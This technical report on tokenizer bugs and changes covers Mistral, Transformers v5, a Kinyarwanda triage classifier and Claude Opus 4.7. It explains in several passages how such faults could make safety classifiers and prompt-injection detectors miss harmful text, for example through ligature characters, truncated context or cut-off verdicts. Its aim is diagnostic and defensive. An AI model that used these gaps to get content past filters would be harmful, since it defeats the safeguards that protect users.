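Neither the old tokenizer nor the corrected one is obviously better for these models, so their owners would have to test both. The corrected tokenizer matches the base model's training but not the owners' later training, which used the wrong split. For a safety classifier built this way, the threshold for blocking a message would also have been set on scores from the wrong split.

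### What a rate below 1% means for whole prompts

Even a small rate per token can affect many prompts. If each token has an independent probability p of differing, the probability that a prompt of n tokens contains at least one difference is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Tokens that differ | 10-token prompt | 100-token prompt | 1,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

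At Mistral's upper limit of 1%, most 100-token prompts would contain a difference. That difference might not change the model's answer, and the published measurements cover only tokens, not refusals or filter results.

However, the differences tend to cluster in certain kinds of text. A Hindi prompt can contain one in almost every word, while a page of ordinary English prose may contain none. If 1% of the tokens differ across 10,000 prompts of 100 tokens each, there are 10,000 differences. If these fall at random, they affect about 6,300 prompts, mostly in one or two places. If they all fall in 200 Hindi prompts, they affect only 2% of the prompts but change half the tokens in each.

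An average score can easily hide the concentrated case. Suppose a classifier that reads text through the faulty tokenizer catches 95% of harmful prompts with the correct split, and that the wrong split lowers this to 60% for the Hindi prompts and leaves the others alone. (These rates are invented.) The overall rate becomes

0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 60% = 94.3%

For Hindi speakers the classifier now misses 40% of harmful prompts instead of 5%, but the average detection rate has fallen by only 0.7 percentage points. In a suite of 500 harmful prompts, the standard error of a 95% detection rate is about one percentage point, so a team could dismiss the fall as chance. A suite written entirely in English might show no fall. Scoring each language and kind of text separately would make the problem easier to detect, as would comparing verdicts on the same prompts before and after the change.

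### The repair and its repairs

The fix reached users in version 4.57.2 of the Transformers library, released on 24 November 2025. Hugging Face's *Releases* describes that version mainly as a fix for "some Mistral tokenizers". Less than 22 hours later, version 4.57.3 replaced it. In the new notes, the maintainers reported a typo related to the patch and a bug that affected people who loaded models only from local files. They apologized, explained that their automated tests had missed the problem, and said they would withdraw 4.57.2. Installers don't choose a withdrawn ("yanked") release from Python's package index by default, but a project that requests that exact version can still get it.

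The code that looked for affected tokenizers caused further problems. Version 4.57.4 made one of the code's checks conditional, again to repair offline loading, according to the notes reproduced in CodSpeed's *Performance History*. Version 5.6.0, dated 22 April in its *release notes* (2026), came about five months after the original fix. NewReleases' *Release v5.6.0* lists three more corrections to the code. One fixed a crash, another stopped the code from contacting Hugging Face's servers unintentionally, and the third made it stop immediately if the model was not from the Mistral family. A later release corrected how the library selects the Mistral tokenizer on machines where mistral-common is also installed, according to NewReleases' *Patch release v5.12.1*.

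Other software needed separate fixes. PyPI's *Toke(n)icer* (2025), the page for a third-party package that corrects known tokenizer faults, records an automatic fix for affected Mistral-family patterns in July 2026. A later release changed how the package decides when to apply it. Keras, a library for building neural networks, had a base class with the GPT-2 and Llama 3 pattern hard-coded. Keras' *MistralTekkenTokenizer* documents a separate class that uses Mistral's pattern instead.

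### False warnings

Before version 5.6.0, Transformers could display a warning about a Mistral fault to people who weren't using a Mistral model. According to the warning, the tokenizer had an incorrect pattern that would lead to incorrect tokenization, and the user should set the option fix_mistral_regex to true. One user, who was loading a Llama 3 tokenizer, complained in Mistral's thread of having read the message "a few thousand times now".

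Following that advice could have broken a working tokenizer. If the option had replaced Llama 3's pattern with Mistral's, the tokenization of numbers would have changed most, because Mistral's pattern separates the digits that Llama 3 groups in threes. A string of eight 3s would have become eight tokens instead of three. Because numbers are common, this could have affected more text than the original Mistral fault did. This is an inference from the two patterns, and no user in the thread reports such damage.

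A team is more likely to ignore the message or hide it. Suppose a company loads 20 different tokenizers, one of which has the fault, and all 20 produce the warning. Only one of the 20 warnings is true, and it differs from the others only in its file path. After a few false alarms, an engineer may reasonably add a rule that removes the message from the logs, which would remove the true warning too. Other unnecessary warnings could also appear alongside this one. Version 5.6.0 fixed unrelated false warnings for at least 40 model architectures and made another warning appear once instead of repeatedly.

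In 2024, the user who discovered the " Arthropoda" change had wanted a more prominent announcement. The Mistral warning was prominent, but it reached people whose tokenizers were fine. The only evidence is a single complaint, so it is unknown how many of them stopped reading the warning. Since version 5.6.0, it should appear only for Mistral-family models, so it is much more likely to be correct when it appears. Teams that filtered it out earlier will not see it unless they remember to remove the filter when they upgrade.

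## Transformers v5 and classifiers that lost part of their tokenizer

In January 2026 Hugging Face released version 5.0.0 of its Transformers library, the first major version in five years. The Mistral fault of 2025 was in the tokenizer file for one family of models, but a mistake in the library's new tokenizer code could affect every model of a given type. Two such mistakes reached users. One removed a table of character replacements from a type of tokenizer that many classifiers use, and the other loaded some models with the wrong kind of tokenizer. Many people were exposed to both. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025), the Python installer pip was installing the library more than three million times a day, and users had published more than 750,000 compatible models.

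### One implementation per model

Version 5 has one implementation of each tokenizer, usually backed by Rust code, instead of two. It also keeps the tokenizer's stages separate from its trained vocabulary and merge rules. Hugging Face compares this to defining a neural network's layers first and filling in the learned weights later. A developer can now create a Llama-type tokenizer with no vocabulary and train it on, say, legal documents. Version 4 had no clean way to do this, because developers could only load tokenizers from a finished model's files.

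Transformers can now load a tokenizer in two ways. It can read every stage from the model's tokenizer.json file, or it can take only the vocabulary from the model's files and build the stages from a tokenizer class, which is the library's own code for that type of model. The second way produces the right tokens only if the class includes every stage of the tokenizer used in the model's training.

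The *Transformers v5 release notes* list six models that now use another model's tokenizer class because the two tokenizers were identical. For example, the multilingual model mT5 uses the class for Google's T5, so a stage missing from T5's class would also be missing for mT5.

Under version 4, Hugging Face maintained a growing set of tests to check that the Python and Rust implementations produced identical output. Version 5 has only one implementation, so Hugging Face dropped these tests and counted that among the benefits of the redesign. The tests might have caught a stage that was missing from one implementation. The obvious substitute was to compare version 5 with version 4, but the maintainers seem to have done this across the library only after the release.

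### The missing table of characters

Many multilingual models use a Unigram tokenizer trained with the SentencePiece library, which stores its character replacements in the model file as a precompiled table. Hugging Face's *Normalizers* describes the stage that applies this table. The software extracts the table from the file automatically, and developers are not meant to build it by hand.

The table consists of a search tree and a string of replacement text, according to *spm precompiled*, the documentation for the Rust package that reads it. A harmless example is "ﬁ", a single character that typesetters use for the letters f and i, and that often remains when someone copies text from a PDF. The normalizer replaces it in four steps:

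1. It takes the three bytes that represent "ﬁ" in the common UTF-8 encoding, which are EF, AC and 81.
2. It follows these bytes through the tree, one branch per byte.
3. At the end of the last branch it finds a number, which is a position in the replacement string.
4. At that position it finds "fi" as two ordinary letters, and it puts them into the text in place of the single character.

Such tables usually follow Unicode's compatibility rules, which also turn the full-width "Ａ" used in Japanese typing into an ordinary "A", "①" into "1", and the single character "…" into three full stops.

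Without the table, the tokenizer has to find "ﬁ" itself in the vocabulary. It will probably fail, because SentencePiece learned the vocabulary from text in which the table had already replaced such characters. The character then becomes the unknown token. The words "fiat" and "flat" show what a classifier would read, leaving aside the marker for the space before each word:

| Text in the message | Input with the table | Input without the table |
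|---|---|---|
| fiat, in ordinary letters | fiat | fiat |
| ﬁat, with the single character "ﬁ" | fiat | unknown, at |
| ﬂat, with the single character "ﬂ" | flat | unknown, at |

In the last two rows, the classifier receives the same input for two different words. The exact pieces depend on the vocabulary. Messages in ordinary letters are unaffected, so a classifier could pass every test in an English suite typed at a keyboard and still misread text from PDFs or full-width letters in Japanese messages. People may also use unusual characters deliberately to mislead a classifier.

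The maintainers restored the table in version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026. According to the *release notes*, Unigram tokenizers had been missing it, and the maintainers "ran an overall v4 vs v5 regression test" and fixed what they had missed. One of their scripts compared the output of two tokenizers on program code and on what was apparently XNLI, a collection of sentences in 15 languages.

A second script, from ArthurZucker (2026), *Auto detect wrong mapping models*, a proposed change to the library dated 26 February, loaded the same model in both ways, printed the normalizer, pre-tokenizer and other stages of each result, and highlighted the differences. This can reveal a missing table even if no test sentence contains a character like "ﬁ", but it can also flag differences that have no effect. ArthurZucker found that the class for Google's Gemma models lacked a pre-tokenizer rule that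 splits text at spaces. Gemma's normalizer replaces every space with another character before that rule runs, so the omission may not have changed any tokens.

### Which classifiers were affected

ArthurZucker called the table "super important for t5 like models". The merged fix also covered XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model from Meta that developers often fine-tune as a classifier, and the translation models NLLB and mBART. The same change fixed other faults, including Gemma's, so a model's inclusion doesn't prove that it had lost the table. The evidence is strong for XLM-RoBERTa, though, because it uses a SentencePiece Unigram tokenizer, the type that the maintainers described as faulty.

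Microsoft's DeBERTa is harder to assess. Its later versions and the multilingual mDeBERTa are a common basis for prompt injection detectors such as Meta's Prompt Guard, which look for text that tries to slip instructions to a language model. These versions also have Unigram tokenizers, but the description of the merged repair doesn't mention DeBERTa.

In release 5.14.1, which came well after the repair, Hugging Face's class for these tokenizers still builds a normalizer without the table. The normalizer replaces line breaks, tabs and repeated spaces with one space, applies a Unicode rule called NFC, and removes any space at the end. NFC combines a letter and a separate accent into one character but leaves "ﬁ" as it is. If the library builds a DeBERTa tokenizer from this class alone, the classifier may read "ﬁ" as unknown. If the library instead reads the stages from tokenizer.json or adds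 the table in another step, the classifier may be unaffected.

| Model family | Did version 5 lose the table before 5.3.0? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| T5 and mT5 | Yes, at least for some models | ArthurZucker's description of the fault |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Very probably | Unigram tokenizer, included in the repair |
| Later DeBERTa versions and mDeBERTa | Unclear | Unigram tokenizer, but the class uses NFC |
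| BERT | No | WordPiece tokenizer, which has no such table |

A team can test its own filter by encoding the single character "ﬁ" and the two letters "fi" under Transformers version 4 and again under its current version. If the two texts produce the same IDs under version 4 but different ones now, the filter's tokenizer no longer replaces "ﬁ" with "fi".

No one appears to have published measurements of a named moderation or prompt-injection filter before and after this fault. The missing table is documented, but any effect on a filter's decisions is inferred from the mechanism. The effect was probably small on average and concentrated in messages with unusual characters. If a team fine-tuned an affected classifier under versions 5.0 to 5.2, the repaired tokenizer no longer matches the classifier's latest training, as with models trained from Mistral's faulty file.

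### The wrong tokenizer class

Most programs load a tokenizer through AutoTokenizer, a part of Transformers that chooses the tokenizer's class. It downloads the tokenizer's configuration file, finds the model type, looks it up in a list and creates a tokenizer of the corresponding class. In version 5, the class can determine the normalizer and pre-tokenizer, so a wrong entry in the list can give a model the wrong ones even when its vocabulary is right.

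Llama-type classes, for example, write a space as "▁", while SmolLM3's vocabulary uses "Ġ", so " world" appears as "Ġworld". If the library loaded SmolLM3's vocabulary into a Llama-type class, the tokenizer would look for "▁world" and not find the token the model learned.

*Release v5.7.0*, the next minor version after 5.6.0 of 22 April, fixed a bug that made AutoTokenizer create the wrong class. According to the release notes, the bug "caused regressions in models like DeepSeek R1", a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The notes include no example of text that was tokenized differently and no measurements of how the model's answers changed. Since R1 is a language model, the safety measure most directly at risk was its own tendency to refuse harmful requests.

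The problem needed fixes in several releases. Version 5.3.0 moved the Olmo 3 model to a general class so that it would keep its own pre-tokenizer. The library also keeps a list of models whose published files name the wrong class, and version 5.6.0 added Step3-VL to it, according to the *release notes*. *Release v5.8.0* corrected the same error for DeepSeek OCR and for R1's distilled versions, which are smaller models trained on R1's output.

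*Prevent AutoTokenizer type mismatch* describes how a tokenizer saved to a local folder could load as a different class if the folder's name contained the name of a model type. A team might therefore have changed its classifier's tokenizer by saving it in a folder called "t5-comparison". The fix removed this use of folder names.

Version 5.7.0 also changed how BPE tokenizers convert IDs back to text, by turning off a clean-up step that removes the space before some punctuation marks. This doesn't change the IDs of incoming text, but a filter that checks decoded text against a word list could miss a phrase containing punctuation if the list's author copied the phrase from output produced before the change.

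### A classifier with a five-token vocabulary

A classifier that has lost its whole vocabulary can still load and return scores. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes this failure in a system for sorting patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, into critical, urgent and routine. Marius Bayizere, an independent researcher in Kigali, fine-tuned afro-xlmr-mini, a small XLM-RoBERTa-type model for African languages. A program generated the 330,000 messages in the dataset from 165 phrases, 150 for training and 15 held out. No patient has used the system, and Bayizere reports its failures without claiming that the classifier is good.

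The tokenizer failure occurred in Bayizere's own test program, which loaded a model folder with no tokenizer files. The library raised no error and returned a tokenizer with five tokens, although the model's weights have entries for 250,002. Every word became the unknown token, so the classifier returned its class prior, which is roughly the answer it would give if it knew only how common each class was in training. The probabilities were well formed, repeated runs gave the same result, and the labels were in the correct order.

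Such a classifier can detect almost nothing except the number of words. "The refund arrived on Tuesday" and "Please cancel my next appointment" both become a start token, five unknown tokens and an end token, so the classifier must give them identical scores.

Bayizere at first blamed the training, which can produce a model that always predicts the same class. But the constant answers contradicted an earlier confusion matrix (a table that compares a model's predictions with the true classes), and this led Bayizere to the missing files. Without that record, Bayizere might not have corrected the diagnosis. The test program now measures the vocabulary size and the share of unknown tokens, and stops if they are wrong. Bayizere recommends running the same check on a fixed text whenever a service starts. The evidence is a single incident noticed during testing, so it shows that the failure can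 happen but not how often.

The failure occurred in Transformers 5.8.1, which already contained the repairs to the character table and to DeepSeek R1's class, so neither of those bugs explains it. A more likely cause is the new ability to create a tokenizer with no vocabulary. When Hugging Face's DeBERTa class receives no vocabulary, it builds one from five special tokens, which stand for padding, unknown text, the start, the end and a masked word. XLM-RoBERTa has five special tokens with the same functions. If its class works the same way, a feature for people who train new tokenizers would also let a folder with missing files load as if it were complete. This is an inference from the code, and Bayizere does not identify the cause.

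A separate experiment in *KinyaMed* tested the classifier with its tokenizer in place. Bayizere took 200 messages, changed their surface form and counted how often the predicted urgency changed:

| Change to the message | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Capital letters | 31.5% |
| One realistic typing error | 21.0% |
| Punctuation removed | 5.0% |
| Extra spaces | 0% |

The tokenizer distinguishes capitals from lowercase letters, so capitalising a message changes its tokens. That may explain the first result, but there are at least two other possible causes. The training data contained no capitalised messages, and the classifier was never more than 55% confident in the critical class, so small changes could easily alter its decision. Bayizere did not separate these causes. The 200 messages also came from only nine distinct sentences, too few to estimate the rates for other text.

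The same experiment would give a misleading result for a classifier without a tokenizer. Capitalising a message doesn't change its word count, so the broken classifier's predictions would stay the same and it would appear stable. Bayizere proposes that a service could compare its predictions for an original message and an altered copy before acting on them, but notes that this would not detect a missing tokenizer.

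### What happens at a fixed threshold

Many filters block a message when a classifier's score for it is at or above a fixed threshold. A classifier that has lost its tokenizer gives nearly every message the same score, so the filter passes nearly all messages if that score is below the threshold and blocks nearly all of them otherwise.

If the classifier returns its class prior, as in *KinyaMed*, c depends on the training data. A classifier trained on data that was 10% harmful would give every message a score of about 0.1, and one trained on data that was 60% harmful would give about 0.6. Suppose that each filter has a threshold of 0.5 and receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. Suppose also that a working filter catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. (All these numbers are invented.)

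| Filter | Harmful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 95 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 98.96% |
| No tokenizer, c = 0.1 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 | 99.00% |
| No tokenizer, c = 0.6 | 100 of 100 | 9,900 of 9,900 | 1.00% |

The filter that passes everything is slightly more accurate than the working one, because harmful messages are rare and the broken filter no longer blocks harmless ones. A team that monitored only overall accuracy would see an improvement. Few users would report the failure, although they would soon complain if the filter blocked every message. An alarm for an unusually low number of blocked messages would catch the problem, but one for an unusually high number would not.

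Changing the threshold cannot make such a filter separate harmful messages from harmless ones. If c is 0.1, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 would make the filter block everything instead of passing everything. If c is very close to the threshold, the small effect of message length could make the filter block long messages and pass short ones, whatever they contained.

Some services send uncertain cases to human reviewers. If c falls in the range for review, every message goes to them. This can also happen when the tokenizer is intact. Bayizere describes a rule that refers a case to a clinician when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. The rule would have referred every case, because confidence in the critical class never exceeded 0.55. A surge in referrals is therefore a reason to check the tokenizer, but it doesn't show that the tokenizer is at fault.

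A missing character table has a more limited effect because it changes the scores only of messages that contain affected characters. A decision changes only if the old and new scores are on opposite sides of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a harmful message copied from a PDF might fall from 0.62 to 0.47 and pass, while another falls from 0.97 to 0.90 and remains blocked. A harmless message might rise from 0.44 to 0.53 and be blocked by mistake. The two kinds of error can partly offset each other in the total number of blocked messages, which might hardly change.

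## Claude Opus 4.7: a new tokenizer behind a hosted service

Users found the faults in the Llama 3 and Mistral tokenizers by loading the files and comparing token IDs, which customers of a hosted model usually can't do. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6, and announced that it had an updated tokenizer. The same input could take roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the type of content. Anthropic advised customers to measure the difference on their own traffic.

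### Independent measurements

The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, ran Opus 4.7's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, through Anthropic's token counter for both models. The prompt came to 7,335 tokens for Opus 4.7, 1.46 times the 5,039 for Opus 4.6. That ratio is above Anthropic's range, but it comes from one text.

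Willison also counted the tokens in a large screenshot, and the count rose from 1,578 to 4,744. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* gives a ceiling of 1,568 tokens per image for older models and 4,784 for newer ones that accept higher resolution. Willison's two counts are close to those ceilings, and the text tokenizer doesn't explain the increase. A customer who compares only total token counts for requests with images could therefore greatly overestimate the change in text.

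OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, had data from real use. Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, analysed more than a million text-only requests from customers whose most-used model had changed from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. OpenRouter records two counts for each request. One is Anthropic's, and the other comes from a simple method called QuadChars, which counts four basic characters (such as English letters and digits) as one token and any other character as a whole token. QuadChars stayed the same, so Summerville divided Anthropic's count by it and compared the median ratios:

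| Prompt size in QuadChars tokens | Ratio for Opus 4.6 | Ratio for Opus 4.7 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 1.11 | 1.62 | 45% |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 42% |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 1.14 | 1.52 | 34% |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | 1.19 | 1.58 | 32% |
| 50,000 to 128,000 | 1.25 | 1.65 | 32% |
| Over 128,000 | 1.30 | 1.73 | 33% |

Summerville cautions that this compares ratios, not the same texts under two tokenizers. If customers had begun to send more Chinese, for example, the ratio could have changed even with the same tokenizer, because QuadChars counts a Chinese character as four English letters. A shift large enough to explain the whole increase seems unlikely, since the customers were the same and the increase appeared at every prompt size. But OpenRouter's Opus traffic is mostly programming, so the figures may not apply to other kinds of text.

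Anthropic's own averages also suggest that the same text takes about a third more tokens on Opus 4.7 than on Opus 4.6. Its *Models overview* lists a million tokens as about 555,000 words or 2.5 million characters on Opus 4.7, compared with 750,000 words or 3.4 million characters on Opus 4.6.

### Later models and current advice

Customers who kept requesting Opus 4.6 by name kept the old tokenizer, because each Claude model name refers to a fixed version. Newer models have moved away from it:

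| Models | Tokenizer |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier | Old |
| Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | New |
| Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | New |
| Haiku 5.5 | New |
| Opus 5.5 | Very probably new |
| Sonnet 5 and 5.5 | Probably the same new one |

The last two rows are partly inferred. Anthropic describes the Haiku 5.5 tokenizer as the one used by "Claude 4.7 and later models", which should include Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* says that Sonnet 5.5 shares Sonnet 5's tokenizer and produces about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6, but doesn't name Opus 4.7.

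Anthropic now gives "roughly 30 percent" as the typical increase. It advises customers to count the same request on both their current model and the one they plan to use, and not to reuse old counts. Its *Migration guide* also recommends raising limits on the length of answers and leaving more room before the software starts to summarize a long conversation. A service that uses both Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 has two tokenizers, so the same conversation has a different number of tokens in each, and a limit of "100,000 tokens" is ambiguous unless it specifies the model.

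### What a token count leaves out

In its announcement, Anthropic told customers that the tokenizer had changed and by roughly how much, but gave no example of the same text split by the old and new tokenizers. The counter described in Anthropic's *Token counting* accepts a whole request and returns one total, without token IDs or the boundaries between tokens. In Anthropic's example, the system prompt "You are a scientist" and the message "Hello, Claude" come to 14 tokens. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic called the total an estimate that might include tokens added by its own systems.

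Two different splits of the same text can also have the same number of tokens. For example, "hugs" is two tokens whether it is split into "hug" and "s" or "hu" and "gs". Some texts at the lower end of Anthropic's range might therefore keep their old token count but have different tokens.

Counting the tokens after each added letter reveals a little more about how a text is split. In the toy tokenizer with the altered merge order, "h", "hu", "hug" and "hugs" take 1, 2, 1 and 3 tokens. The final s adds two tokens, so it must have changed the split of the earlier letters. But the counts alone don't show that the three pieces are "h", "u" and "gs".

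Customers who can't see token IDs can't build filters from them, so they avoid the broken ID lists that the Llama 3 change could cause. Their main risk comes from limits measured in tokens.

### How much text fits in the same limit

If a text takes r times as many tokens as before, a limit of B new tokens holds as much text as B/r old tokens did. For a conversation history limited to 100,000 tokens:

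| Increase in tokens, r | Text that still fits, in old tokens | Text lost | Limit needed to keep all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100,000 | 0% | 100,000 |
| 1.30 | 76,900 | 23.1% | 130,000 |
| 1.35 | 74,100 | 25.9% | 135,000 |
| 1.46 | 68,500 | 31.5% | 146,000 |

The last row uses Willison's ratio for a single system prompt, and a real conversation would have its own.

According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Anthropic's programming interface returns an error, rather than silently shortening the input, if the input exceeds the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take into account. Any silent cuts come from the software around the model. Chat interfaces may drop the oldest text first, and developers often write their own rules for cutting text to save money, with limits far below the million tokens that Opus 4.7 accepts.

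Suppose a conversation is 100,000 old tokens long. The first 2,000 contain the developer's instructions. At about token 20,000, the user mentions wanting to get into a former partner's email account. The last 20,000 are a new message that contains a long document and a question about resetting passwords. At a ratio of 1.46, the service must remove 31,500 old tokens' worth of text:

| Where the service cuts | What the model no longer receives |
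|---|---|
| The beginning | The instructions and the remark about the former partner |
| The beginning, but the instructions are protected | The remark about the former partner |
| The end | The whole new message and some of the text before it |
| The middle | Text from about token 34,000 to token 66,000 |

Without the remark, the question about passwords looks routine, and the model may answer a request it would otherwise have refused. This example is invented. Willison and Summerville report token counts, answer lengths and costs, not safety failures.

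Some services use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary when the conversation reaches a set number of tokens. With the new tokenizer, this happens after less text. The summary may preserve the remark, omit it or make it vaguer.

Output limits can cause a different failure. Suppose a service uses a Claude model to screen messages, and the model explains its reasoning before giving a verdict. If a typical answer took 400 tokens with the old tokenizer and the limit is 500, a 30% increase brings the answer to 520 tokens, and the limit cuts off the verdict. A program that treats a missing verdict as approval would let the message through. Newer models may also generate thinking tokens before they answer, and these count towards the same limit.

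### When a filter scans less text

If a service uses the main model's tokenizer to shorten messages before a separate classifier screens them, the number of characters the classifier reads is

min(B × c, W)

where B is the service's limit in main-model tokens, c is the average number of characters per token, and W is the number of characters that fit in the classifier's window. Using Anthropic's averages, c falls from 3.4 to 2.5. Suppose W is 2,000:

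| Service's limit in main-model tokens | Characters scanned before | Characters scanned after |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,700 | 1,250 |
| 700 | 2,000 | 1,750 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

In the last row, the classifier's own window was already the tighter limit, so the new tokenizer doesn't change what the classifier scans. In the first row, the classifier no longer scans a harmful instruction that begins at character 1,400. This matters most if the main model still receives the full message. If the service gives both models the same shortened text, the main model doesn't receive the instruction either.

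Some filters scan a long document in overlapping windows so that a harmful passage cut by the end of one window appears whole in the next. Any passage no longer than the overlap fits entirely within at least one window. If the service sets the overlap at 100 tokens, measured with the main model's tokenizer, the new tokenizer shrinks it from about 340 characters to 250. A 300-character passage that used to fit within one window may now be split between two, and the classifier may flag neither part.

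A service can avoid both problems by measuring the text with the classifier's tokenizer. If the classifier is a Claude model, upgrading it from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 changes that tokenizer too, so the service needs to recalculate its windows.

### Why a change in behaviour can't be credited to the tokenizer

In the Llama 3 and Mistral cases, the model stayed the same while the software split its input differently. Opus 4.7 is a new model with its own tokenizer, so text split this way is its normal input. If it refuses more or fewer requests than Opus 4.6 did, the tokenizer is only one of several possible causes.

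Anthropic changed more than the tokenizer in this release. Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally, so prompts written for earlier models can produce unexpected results. It also thinks more at the higher levels of the effort setting, which controls how much work the model puts into an answer. Anthropic also added safeguards that automatically block high-risk cybersecurity requests. These safeguards could increase the number of blocked requests in a safety test even if the model's own tendency to refuse stayed the same.

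In Anthropic's safety results, Opus 4.7 resisted prompt injection better than Opus 4.6 but was modestly more prone to giving overly detailed harm-reduction advice about controlled substances. Anthropic does not attribute either result to the tokenizer in its announcement.

Answer lengths also changed in Summerville's data. The median fell from 302 tokens to 114 for prompts under 2,000 tokens, but rose from 191 to 248 for prompts of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. These are QuadChars counts, so the answers themselves changed in length and weren't just counted differently by the new tokenizer. Customers may also have asked different questions.

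Later upgrades show that behaviour can change while the tokenizer stays the same. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped Fable 5.1 from thinking but doesn't stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists a lower default effort level than in Opus 5, more thinking at each level and an additional biology safety classifier, but no new tokenizer.

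To isolate the tokenizer's effect, Anthropic would have to train two models that differed only in their tokenizers. If both trained on the same text, the one with the new tokenizer would process about a third more tokens and need more computing power, but if both trained on the same number of tokens, it would see less text. Anthropic says that the new tokenizer contributes to better performance on many tasks, but neither the announcement nor the *Migration guide* reports such an experiment. Customers can't run one, and if the service accepts only text, they can't test how the hosted model responds to the same text split into different tokens.

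They can, however, test whether a length limit is responsible. A team can run the new model on the same long conversations with the old token limit and with one high enough to hold all the text that used to fit. If the model repeatedly answers a harmful request under the old limit but refuses it under the higher one, the likely cause is the text that the old limit cut off. If it answers under both, the cause is probably something else in the upgrade, which could still be the tokenizer.

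## Text joined in pieces: where one token ends and the next begins

The same text can get different token IDs even when the tokenizer hasn't changed, because software often encodes text in parts. For example, a chat service may keep the IDs of a long conversation and encode only the newest message. If A and B are two pieces of text, encode(A) followed by encode(B) is not always the same as encode(AB).

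*TokTier* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) gives an example from the Llama 3.1 8B tokenizer. One request ends in "_pipe", where the underscore stands for a space, and the next request adds "line". The tokenizer produces the tokens "_pipe" and "line" if it encodes the pieces separately, but the single token "_pipeline" if it encodes them together. In the first request, the pre-tokenizer ends a chunk after "_pipe" only because the text stops there. When "line" is added, it becomes part of the same chunk, and the merge rules can join the whole chunk into one token. A filter that checks for the ID of "_pipeline" would therefore miss the word when its pieces are encoded separately.

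### Adding new text to a long conversation

Coding agents, in which a language model reads files and runs tools to complete a programming task, send the whole transcript so far with each call to the model. This gives services a strong reason to tokenize only the new text. In 153,951 calls that Zhang and Cao collected from six users, the median call added about 1,400 characters to a transcript that was typically around 100,000 tokens long. Services already save the model's internal results for the unchanged part of a prompt in a prefix cache, but most still tokenize the full text every time. When the cache holds nearly the whole prompt, tokenization can take 64% of the time before the first token of the answer.

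One shortcut is to encode the new text along with a fixed amount of the old text before it. Zhang and Cao found counterexamples to every rule of this kind that they tried. Such rules can fail on long numbers. Llama 3's pattern groups digits in threes from the left, so "12345678" becomes 123, 456 and 78. If the software starts again from the second digit, it gets 234, 567 and 8. The two groupings don't line up until the number ends, however long it is.

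Their own software, TokTier, checks each join before accepting it:

1. It takes the last 512 characters of the old text, adds the new text and encodes both together.
2. In the old part, it looks for a run of tokens that agree with the stored ones in both position and ID.
3. It accepts the run only if it has at least two tokens, covers more characters than the longest token in the vocabulary, and contains a place where the split to the right cannot depend on the text to the left.
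4. If the check fails, it doubles the amount of old text, up to five times, and then encodes everything from the beginning.

In a replay of 56,052 additions to agents' transcripts, 56,049 passed at the first attempt and the other three passed after one doubling. Two of the 17 tokenizer families that Zhang and Cao examined don't meet the method's conditions, so TokTier always encodes their text in full.

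Similar joins arise when software splits one long text among several processors. LoPT ("lossless parallel tokenization") encodes overlapping chunks and matches their tokens in the overlap. *Delta Tokenizer* (2026), a follow-up to *TokTier*, shows that LoPT's matching, as published, is not exact. Zhang and Cao report that LoPT's retries limit the resulting errors on ordinary text.

### Prompts that end in a space or halfway through a word

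When a model continues a prompt, it writes the second piece but can't change the prompt's last token. This is why OLMo 2 gave "ld" such a low probability after "Hello wor".

A space at the end of a prompt has a similar effect. The splitting patterns of Llama 3 and Mistral Small 3.1 keep a word in the same chunk as the space before it, so in training the model usually saw " Paris" with its space. If the prompt is "The capital of France is " with a space at the end, that space becomes a separate token. The model then has to produce "Paris" without a space, after a token that rarely came before a word in training.

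Numbers are an exception, because neither pattern lets digits share a chunk with a space. A lone space is therefore the normal token before a number, which suggests that a stray space at the end of a prompt may make the model more likely to begin its answer with a digit. A stray space could also matter for a safety filter that prompts a language model for a verdict and ends the prompt with "Verdict: ". If the filter compares the model's probabilities for " safe" and " unsafe", each with a leading space, it is comparing the wrong tokens, because the prompt already ends with a space.

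Token healing, a feature of the open-source library Guidance, addresses both problems by backing up before the model generates anything. The software removes the last token of the prompt and requires the model's first new token to begin with the removed text. If C is the set of tokens that meet this condition, the probability of each token t in C becomes

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(s)

where the sum runs over every token s in C. All other tokens get a probability of zero.

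For "Hello wor", the software removes " wor" and allows only tokens that begin with those characters. After "Hello", OLMo 2 gives the intended continuation, " world", a probability of 0.03. Suppose the other allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.001 (an invented number). The probability of " world" then rises to 0.03/0.031, or about 97%. For the prompt about France, the software removes the space and allows any token that begins with one, including " Paris".

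Removing one token is not always enough. In the toy tokenizer with its original merge order, "hu" is two tokens, "h" and "u". If the intended word is "hug", healing removes only the "u", and the model can continue with "ug". This produces "h" and "ug", but the model learned "hug" as one token. The software would have to remove both tokens, and the counterexamples in *TokTier* suggest that no fixed number is always enough.

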